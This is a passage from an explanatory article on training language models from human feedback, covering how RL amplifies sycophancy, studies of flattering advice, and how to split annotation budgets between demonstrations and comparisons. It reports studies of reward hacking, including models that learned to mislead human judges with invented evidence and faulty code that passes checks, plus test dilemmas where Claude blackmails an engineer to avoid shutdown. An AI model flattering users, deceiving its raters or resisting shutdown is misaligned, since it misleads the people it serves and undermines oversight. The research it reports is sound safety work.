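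change in the rate of sycophantic answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the rate before RL, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over sycophantic and other answers, and Z is the average over all answers. For the model that started at 50%, the formula gives a rise of 0.25 × 54.3 / 28.2, or 0.48, which takes the rate to 98%. If p is zero, the rate stays at zero, so this process can strengthen only a habit the model already has. Because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can raise the rate even when corrections score better on average.

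The same process also strengthens good preferences. If raters dislike a missed flaw more than they like praise, the critical answer scores higher, and RL makes the model criticise more consistently. A slight preference for agreement matters most when the answers otherwise seem equally good, perhaps because the rater has not checked them.

### How strongly people favour agreement

A figure of 55% is realistic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 described each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the labellers' choices from these features. This model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No feature changed an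 answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the bias varies between collections of human comparisons. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. The figure was only 52% in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

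Many of these users were right, so agreeing with them was often appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that, on requests for personal advice, preferred answers offered more emotional validation than rejected ones but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

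Optimising against a reward model trained partly on such data had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by RL, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked, and more often repeated their mistakes. But the same reward model also rewarded qualities other than agreement, and when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy became less common, including repeating users' mistakes.

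### Errors that raters miss

People may also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers compare persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with truthful answers that explained the error. The workers were judging someone else's mistake, so they had no pride at stake, but they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful answer, though less often for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

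Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such errors more common. One model answered questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human judges had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

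| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges approved before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general human preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After one version of the training, the judges did worse than chance, with an error rate above the 50% that guessing would produce. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model's reward was based on a few simple tests, like those the judges usually wrote. After RLHF, some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote, and they were also harder to read.

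In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reported serious faults in this set-up. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models did not receive the stories as input. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human judging.

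The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But the judges did approve more wrong answers, and something similar could happen wherever work is too long or difficult for raters to check. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people.

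### What flattering advice does to people

People who rate personal advice may not notice any harm it does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two of which had appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title, with 2,405 participants in total. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

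Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. They also rated themselves 25–62% more in the right than participants who had received criticism, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. In one experiment, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but flattery affected both groups equally.

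These experiments had no neutral condition, and they measured intentions immediately after the advice. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people the model reassured may have been right. Even so, the ratings clearly failed to capture something that matters, because a thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation would record the user's higher opinion of the answer but not the missing apology.

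### Possible remedies

One option is to give raters better instructions. The Community Alignment results show that people do not always reward agreement. But the instructions may not explain the difference, because the annotators, prompts and answers also differed from those in the other collections. Instructions also have limits. Wen and colleagues trained their judges and paid them for accuracy, but the judges still missed many errors.

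An AI model could help raters catch those errors by writing more thorough tests for a program, criticising an answer or arguing for the opposite conclusion. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help has not tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes. It would probably do less for a rater who sees the flattery and likes it.

Developers can also write down principles and build them into the reward, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before the conversations it scored. However, a principle has little effect unless the reward or a test enforces it. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

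AI judges can also reward inappropriate agreement when their grading criteria emphasise good values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to make a judge favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

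Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RL. Developers would still need to know when the user is wrong, because otherwise the penalty would also discourage justified agreement.

The most direct remedy for what went wrong in April 2025 is to measure flattery before release. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trials with users look good. These tests need to distinguish flattery from fair agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automatic grader that first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, then whether the answer challenges it. The grader agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

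Published tests suggest sycophancy is widespread among language models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Newer models have since replaced many of the models they tested. In a 2026 test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

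### Whether demonstrations avoid the problem

Imitation copies the demonstrators' bias but should not amplify it. If 55% of demonstrators praise the weak business plan, a model that imitates them perfectly praises it 55% of the time, compared with 98% in the RL example.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three tests for a total of nine comparisons. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

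SFT raised sycophancy scores on requests for personal advice and similar prompts from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. When a user disputed a correct answer, however, SFT models gave in less often than base models. The finished models still switched to a wrong answer in 43–68% of these cases.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training examples produced a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy. On average, SFT and preference examples produced it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In the preference data, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones for all three models, so the comparisons did favour sycophancy.

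These results do not rule out human preferences as a cause. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so the demonstrations may have passed on a bias that began with comparisons. The three models also learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method, so the results do not show how much RL against a reward model would have added. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came after preference training, during RL with verifiable rewards.

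## Dividing an annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Comparisons cost money and can teach a model to flatter, which is a reason to ask how far demonstrations can go without them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for demonstrations in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no comparisons and no RL. People often liked its answers at least as much as those of assistants trained with RLHF.

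The researchers put most of their effort into choosing the examples. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and took 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts as much as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, they used only top answers with a score of at least 10, so human preferences influenced this dataset too, through visitors' votes that cost the researchers nothing.

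Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, an RLHF model. These models were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's, so the results don't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data. A fairer test compared LIMA with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 machine-written examples of the Alpaca dataset, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA.

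Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports this view by getting strong performance from a base model with a carefully designed prompt and no fine-tuning.

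### Style and ability

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solutions to grade-school maths problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the copy trained on LIMA got 14.7% right and the copy trained on maths solutions got 46.5%.

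GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging instructions, still preferred the first model's maths answers 84.4% of the time and the second model's 0.24%. It apparently favoured chatty, well-presented answers even when the result was wrong. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. But the maths result suggests caution about LIMA's win rates, since many of its test prompts had no single answer to check.

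The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the dataset grew, and accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, doubling the accuracy would take 2⁵, or 32, times as many examples. Demonstrations can therefore keep improving a model long after it has learned the right style, but the number needed for each further gain rises rapidly.

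Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model. The program includes any data, prompt or new parameters needed to adapt the model. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, while a post-trained model needed far less.

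This measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. An annotation budget pays for that work, so a change that is small in kilobytes can still take a great deal of human time.

### How DPO trains on comparisons directly

The main experiment on dividing a budget uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, written here in full:

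π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would require a score for every possible answer, which is impractical. However, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a particular policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

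The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. Putting the difference into the usual loss for comparisons gives

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

where y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred. This is an ordinary classification problem: the policy's own probabilities have to predict which answer the labeller chose. The policy does not have to write anything during training.

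Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers y₁ is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂, the prediction rises only to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. For the prediction to reach 82%, the odds of y₁ against y₂ have to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million, which is a change of about 4% per token if each answer is 200 tokens long.

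Like reward model training, DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on summaries, dialogue and the tone of film reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RL with PPO.

### Getting more from demonstrations

SFT uses demonstrations rather inefficiently. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a special case of RL in which an attempt earns a reward only if it reproduces the demonstration exactly. Several methods try to learn more from the same demonstrations by also using the model's own answers.

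Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, turn demonstrations into comparisons. Their method, DITTO, assumes that a person's own writing is better than anything the model would write. After brief SFT, the model answers the same prompts, and DPO trains it on pairs in which the demonstration is always the preferred answer. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats. DITTO also uses some pairs in which a later version's answer is preferred to an earlier one's. In a study with 16 people, who each supplied four emails, DITTO won 68.8% of blind comparisons with other methods, while SFT on the same emails won 55.5%.

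One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of model answers to see how many comparisons would replace four demonstrations. Training on all 500 brought no improvement relative to DITTO when an ordinary assistant had written the pairs. Matching DITTO still took more than 500 comparisons when the assistant had first learned from the four demonstrations. Even at 15 seconds each, 500 comparisons take about two hours.

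This is only one person's data, but the explanation is plausible. If neither of two generic emails sounds like the person choosing between them, the choice gives little information about that person's style. Comparing clips of an untrained policy playing Montezuma's Revenge has the same problem.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to much larger datasets. In its method, SPIN, each new version of the model learns to prefer the demonstrations to the previous version's answers. Starting from a model that had already been through SFT, four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the SFT examples raised the model's average on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. OpenAI models had written these examples, so the result does not show how much SPIN would gain from human-written ones. In theory, the best SPIN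 can do is match the demonstrations, which is also the goal of SFT.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use the change that SFT made to the model as a reward:

r(x, y) = log[π_SFT(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

This method rewards answers that SFT made more likely, so RL pushes the model further in the same direction. Unlike SPIN, it can use new prompts without example answers. With Mistral 7B, it raised the average on four tests from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43, while SPIN reached 28.29. Most of the gain came from conversation and following instructions. Maths accuracy rose only from 46.47% to 46.93%, so extending the direction of SFT seems to improve style more than reasoning.

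### An experiment with equal budgets

None of these methods determines whether the next dollar is better spent on a demonstration or a comparison, and the 2020 work on Reddit summaries did not test this. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested it in *Balancing the Budget* with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with some smaller models from the same families, and trained a separate model for each task.

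| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit users' summaries | human comparisons from the 2020 study | GPT-4o's preference against a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | highest-rated answers from the HelpSteer datasets | highest-rated against lowest-rated answers | GPT-4o's preference against a reference answer |
| Following instructions | examples from the Tülu 3 project | pairs from the same project | instructions followed |
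| Grade-school maths | correct solutions by GPT-4o | pairs of solutions scored by GPT-4o | correct answers on GSM8K |

The total budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each total, the researchers tried five mixes, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the data. They trained the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then on the comparisons with DPO. This part of the study assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, so each counted as one example.

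With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, mixes with more comparisons tended to do better, as long as they included some demonstrations. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), another preference training method, produced a similar pattern. In mathematics, however, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

The mix of demonstrations and comparisons could matter more than the amount of data. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger dataset had more of both, so the extra 13,750 demonstrations seem to have added almost nothing.

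One explanation is that the model had already learned most of what it could from these demonstrations. The maths demonstrations were also repetitive, because GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and a set of 15,000 had to include multiple solutions to the same problem. Long SFT may also have made the model less responsive to DPO, though the experiment did not test this.

### Why comparisons need some demonstrations first

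Leaving out demonstrations worked badly. When DPO started from the base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely fixed it and improved performance by 15–20% on analytical tests such as GSM8K.

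They looked for the cause by reading the answers to 50 maths problems. The base model often replied with just a word or a short phrase, even when told to work step by step. After training on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it wrote more steps, but its reasoning was often rambling. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it followed the required format and gave more focused solutions.

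One problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without any working. After 1,000 demonstrations, the model correctly added the prices of the heels to get $99, but then subtracted the $5. After 10,000 comparisons alone, it repeated the same meaningless sum until its answer ended. The model trained on both got $104.

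The DPO formula suggests why. A step-by-step solution is very unlikely under the base model, and DPO penalises moving far from it. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability falls faster. A little SFT makes the right kind of answer common before DPO begins. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended a version of this, in which the model is first trained to imitate the preferred answers when no SFT model is available.

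This helps reconcile the results with LIMA. A model can learn a format from a few hundred or a thousand demonstrations, after which comparisons are often a better use of money. But LIMA's success in conversation does not mean the model has learned everything it needs for maths.

### What the money buys

If demonstrations and comparisons differ in price, the best way to split a budget between them depends on whether the budget is measured in dollars or in examples. Raghavendra and colleagues use prices for human annotation from earlier work, $0.50–1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. A demonstration therefore costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a comparison. The paper gives the range as 1 to 2 times, which does not follow from these prices.

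The price of a human comparison also varies. Banerjee and colleagues put it at about $1.30, which would make a comparison more expensive than a demonstration at the prices above. For synthetic maths data generated with GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about two to one. Computing costs are small compared with the cost of human labour, since fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75.

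The researchers then recalculated their maths and instruction-following results for other prices, with a demonstration costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. In most cases it was still better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Extra demonstrations were worthwhile mainly when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

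Prices of around a dollar are realistic only for short, simple work. The researchers' own answers in LIMA averaged 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words. At $30 an hour, the rate Shaikh and colleagues paid their participants, a dollar buys two minutes of work. If a good answer takes 20 minutes to write and comparing two such answers takes two minutes, a demonstration costs $10 and a comparison costs $1. The same $6,700 then buys 670 demonstrations or 6,700 comparisons.

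Expert work can change the ratio in either direction. Suppose a specialist who charges $150 an hour needs an hour to solve a problem and 15 minutes to decide which of two solutions is better. A demonstration costs $150 and a comparison $37.50, so $15,000 buys 100 demonstrations or 400 comparisons. Even so, SFT alone performed best in this range in the equal-budget study, and the specialist has nothing useful to compare until the model can produce a reasonable solution. If both solutions contain subtle mistakes, judging them may take as long as solving the problem, in which case comparisons are no cheaper than demonstrations.

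Demonstrations can also be almost free, as the Reddit summaries and most of LIMA's examples were. It then makes sense to use the existing demonstrations and spend the budget on comparisons.

### How far the equal-budget results extend

The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the best mix probably depends on model size. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that larger models gained more from additional demonstrations. Larger models may also need fewer demonstrations before preference training can work, since the cold-start problem was milder in the larger models of the equal-budget study. Raghavendra and colleagues also point to recent reasoning models that improved through RL without SFT.

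The comparisons were offline, so the model learned from a fixed set of answers and never received judgements of its latest attempts. In the robotics and Atari experiments, fresh comparisons were important for keeping the reward model accurate. Shaikh and colleagues found something similar with DITTO, whose win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its answers at the start of training instead of writing new ones as it improved. The equal-budget study may therefore underestimate what comparisons can do, although online training would also cost more to run.

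GPT-4o judged two of the four tasks, which is a reason for caution because it preferred wrong but well-presented maths answers in the earlier study. The maths results are safer because the test checks the final answer. They include both the match between 5,000 and 20,000 examples and the clearest case of the cold-start problem.

A more basic problem is that the comparisons themselves depended on demonstrations. The researchers produced the maths pairs with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. Every mix that included comparisons therefore relied on those demonstrations, but the budget did not count them. The pairs of Reddit summaries also relied on earlier demonstrations.

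The preferred answer in a pair is also an example of good behaviour, and DPO usually pushes the model somewhat towards producing it. If a stronger model wrote that answer, part of the benefit of training on the pair may come from imitating the stronger model. A stricter experiment would have the learner write both answers, and the budget would include everything needed to get it to the point where it can.

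### Demonstrations that explain the reasons

The content of demonstrations can matter more than their number, although the equal-budget study treats demonstrations of a given task as interchangeable. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal unethically. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

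The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF, worked even worse, probably because that model evaluated these situations poorly.

They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant's actions were as good as before, but it now explained the values behind them. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

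Training on a very different dataset of 3 million tokens achieved the same result. In this dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but does not face one itself. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the original test.

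These results show that imitation can generalise well beyond the situations in its examples, but not that demonstrations are better than comparisons or rewards, since Kutasov and colleagues reported similar effects from RL on the same prompts with suitable rewards. Claude wrote the examples, so the savings are in tokens, not hours of human labour. All the tests were Anthropic's own, and most used two of its models.

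What a model learns from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models fine-tuned on the same examples could learn different values if the earlier documents differed. An example shows what to do in one situation, but several principles may fit it equally well, and the documents influence which one the model applies in other situations.

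Kutasov and colleagues found that documents of this kind also helped Claude. In one experiment, the documents and fictional stories about AIs behaving well together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the researchers trained a smaller model on such documents and high-quality demonstrations, then applied RL aimed at harmlessness. Throughout the RL run, this model kept its advantage over one that had started with only generic fine-tuning.

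## Why a learned reward can beat direct training on the same comparisons

The equal-budget study used DPO, which skips the reward model. RLHF, which trains a reward model and then uses it for RL, often produces a better policy from the same comparisons, although in theory the extra steps should not help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why they often do.

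A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, because transforming data can lose information but cannot add any (the data processing inequality). The policy's new answers add no human judgement either, because the reward model, rather than a person, labels them using what it learned from the original comparisons. In the robotics and Atari experiments, however, people kept judging new clips, so online training did add information.

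### When both routes reach the same policy

Direct training uses the policy itself as a reward model. Leaving out the reference model for simplicity, the score of an answer is

r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Let R be the set of scoring functions that ordinary reward models can express, and R(Π) the set that policies can express. Swamy and colleagues proved that, if training finds the exact optimum,

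R = R(Π) implies π_RLHF = π_direct

In this version, the RL step has an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, instead of a KL penalty. Reward learning and direct training minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, log π_direct. The best policy for a reward r under the entropy bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). When r is log π_direct, exp(r) is π_direct, so RL only recovers the policy that direct training already found.

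Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and labellers choose A 80% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 0.8. A reward model learns to score A higher than B by log 4, or about 1.39, and RL on that reward gives A odds of four to one, which is also a probability of 0.8.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO and to RLHF with a KL penalty, as long as the policy network can represent the best possible policy.

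A third theorem concerns a linear variant of SPIN, which simply raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of a fresh answer from the current policy. On average, its gradient is identical to that of SFT, because the second part cancels out:

average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so a policy cannot make everything it writes less likely. This theorem does not depend on what the networks can express, but it covers only the linear variant, so it does not contradict the gains that the SPIN paper reports.

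### The same comparisons with different results

The researchers then tested the theory on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then trained it with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also added a layer to the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained it as a reward model on the same comparisons.

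For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The policy then trained on pairs made up of the top and bottom summaries for each post. The researchers used DPO's loss and the same settings for both methods, so the methods differed only in their training pairs.

The win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* measure how often GPT-4o chose a model's summary over a human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

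| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 percentage points at both model sizes when both methods started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. For the smaller model, a second pass through the human comparisons added 2.5 points to offline DPO, while a round of online training added 9.6.

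To check whether the online models had learned to exploit GPT-4o's tastes, the researchers also measured how well the policies met the training objective itself, which does not involve GPT-4o. Online training still came out ahead.

### Explanations that fell short

A policy may learn more from its own answers than from answers written by other people or models. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain where the benefit comes from, since the reward model's labels for the policy's own answers add no new information. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any answers.

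Another possible explanation is that DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, so its KL penalty may not control how far the policy drifts on other answers. This probably contributes to the gap, but adding a KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers does not fully close it. The two methods in the experiment also used the same form of regularisation.

The researchers nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, but the win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. We would expect a larger gain if redundant examples made the best policy easier to find, as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution.

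Reward models might also make better use of varied data than direct training does. The human comparisons covered summaries from many sources, so the researchers tested this explanation on a narrower dataset of summaries from the SFT model alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and further online training raised this to 65.2%, which they took as evidence against the explanation. However, online training from the SFT model reached only 58.8%, so its lead over offline DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2. Varied data may therefore explain more of the gap than they concluded.

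The last of these explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. In the experiments, an ordinary reward model did pick better summaries from a policy's output than the policy's own probabilities did. But it was also better at predicting held-out human choices of the familiar kind. On a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5, the smaller reward model scored 0.593, while a DPO policy used as a reward model scored 0.526. Part of that difference could arise because DPO moves its predictions away from 50% slowly. But picking the best of several summaries depends only on their order, and the reward model did better on that test too. It remains unclear why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ even on familiar examples.

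### Judging as a simpler task than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a learned reward helps because of a generation–verification gap, where good work is easier to recognise than to produce. A simple rule may be enough to judge a summary, even if writing a good one takes a complicated policy. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a given set of comparisons will train a reward model better than it trains a policy. RL then uses the reward model to improve the policy, which takes more computation but no further human data.

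In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn what counts as success from only some comparisons in which a run that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats other runs. But training a policy directly requires comparisons that establish the right direction at every cell.

The difference can be large. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, give a bound on the error of a preference model, with probability at least 1 − δ:

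average squared error ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

Here N is the number of candidate functions, one of which must be correct, n is the number of comparisons, and the error is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and true preference probabilities. If any cell in a 400-cell maze with a known map could be the goal, there are 400 candidate rewards. With four directions to choose from at each cell, there are 4⁴⁰⁰ candidate policies. For δ = 0.05, the same guarantee requires about 62 times as many comparisons for the policies as for the rewards.

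Real networks have no such list of candidates. Reward models are often as large as the policies they train, so in principle they can express equally complicated functions. The argument therefore depends on training favouring simple functions. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research suggesting that it does, though researchers disagree about why.

The token-by-token form of a policy adds to the difficulty. A reward model scores only finished answers, but a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow. Under the entropy bonus, the value of a possible next token is

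Q(text so far, token) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum covers every complete answer y that begins that way. Even when r is simple, Q may not be. Training a policy directly on comparisons amounts to learning Q without first learning r.

RL on a simple reward model searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which are a small part of the policies the network could represent. A theorem shows that if the network can represent those policies exactly, RLHF gives the same result as direct training restricted to them. It is unclear how to impose that restriction without first fitting a reward model.

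The researchers found that reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at choosing among a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simple. This test involved only light optimisation, with at most 25 summaries to choose from. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under heavier optimisation.

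### Tests where judging is no easier

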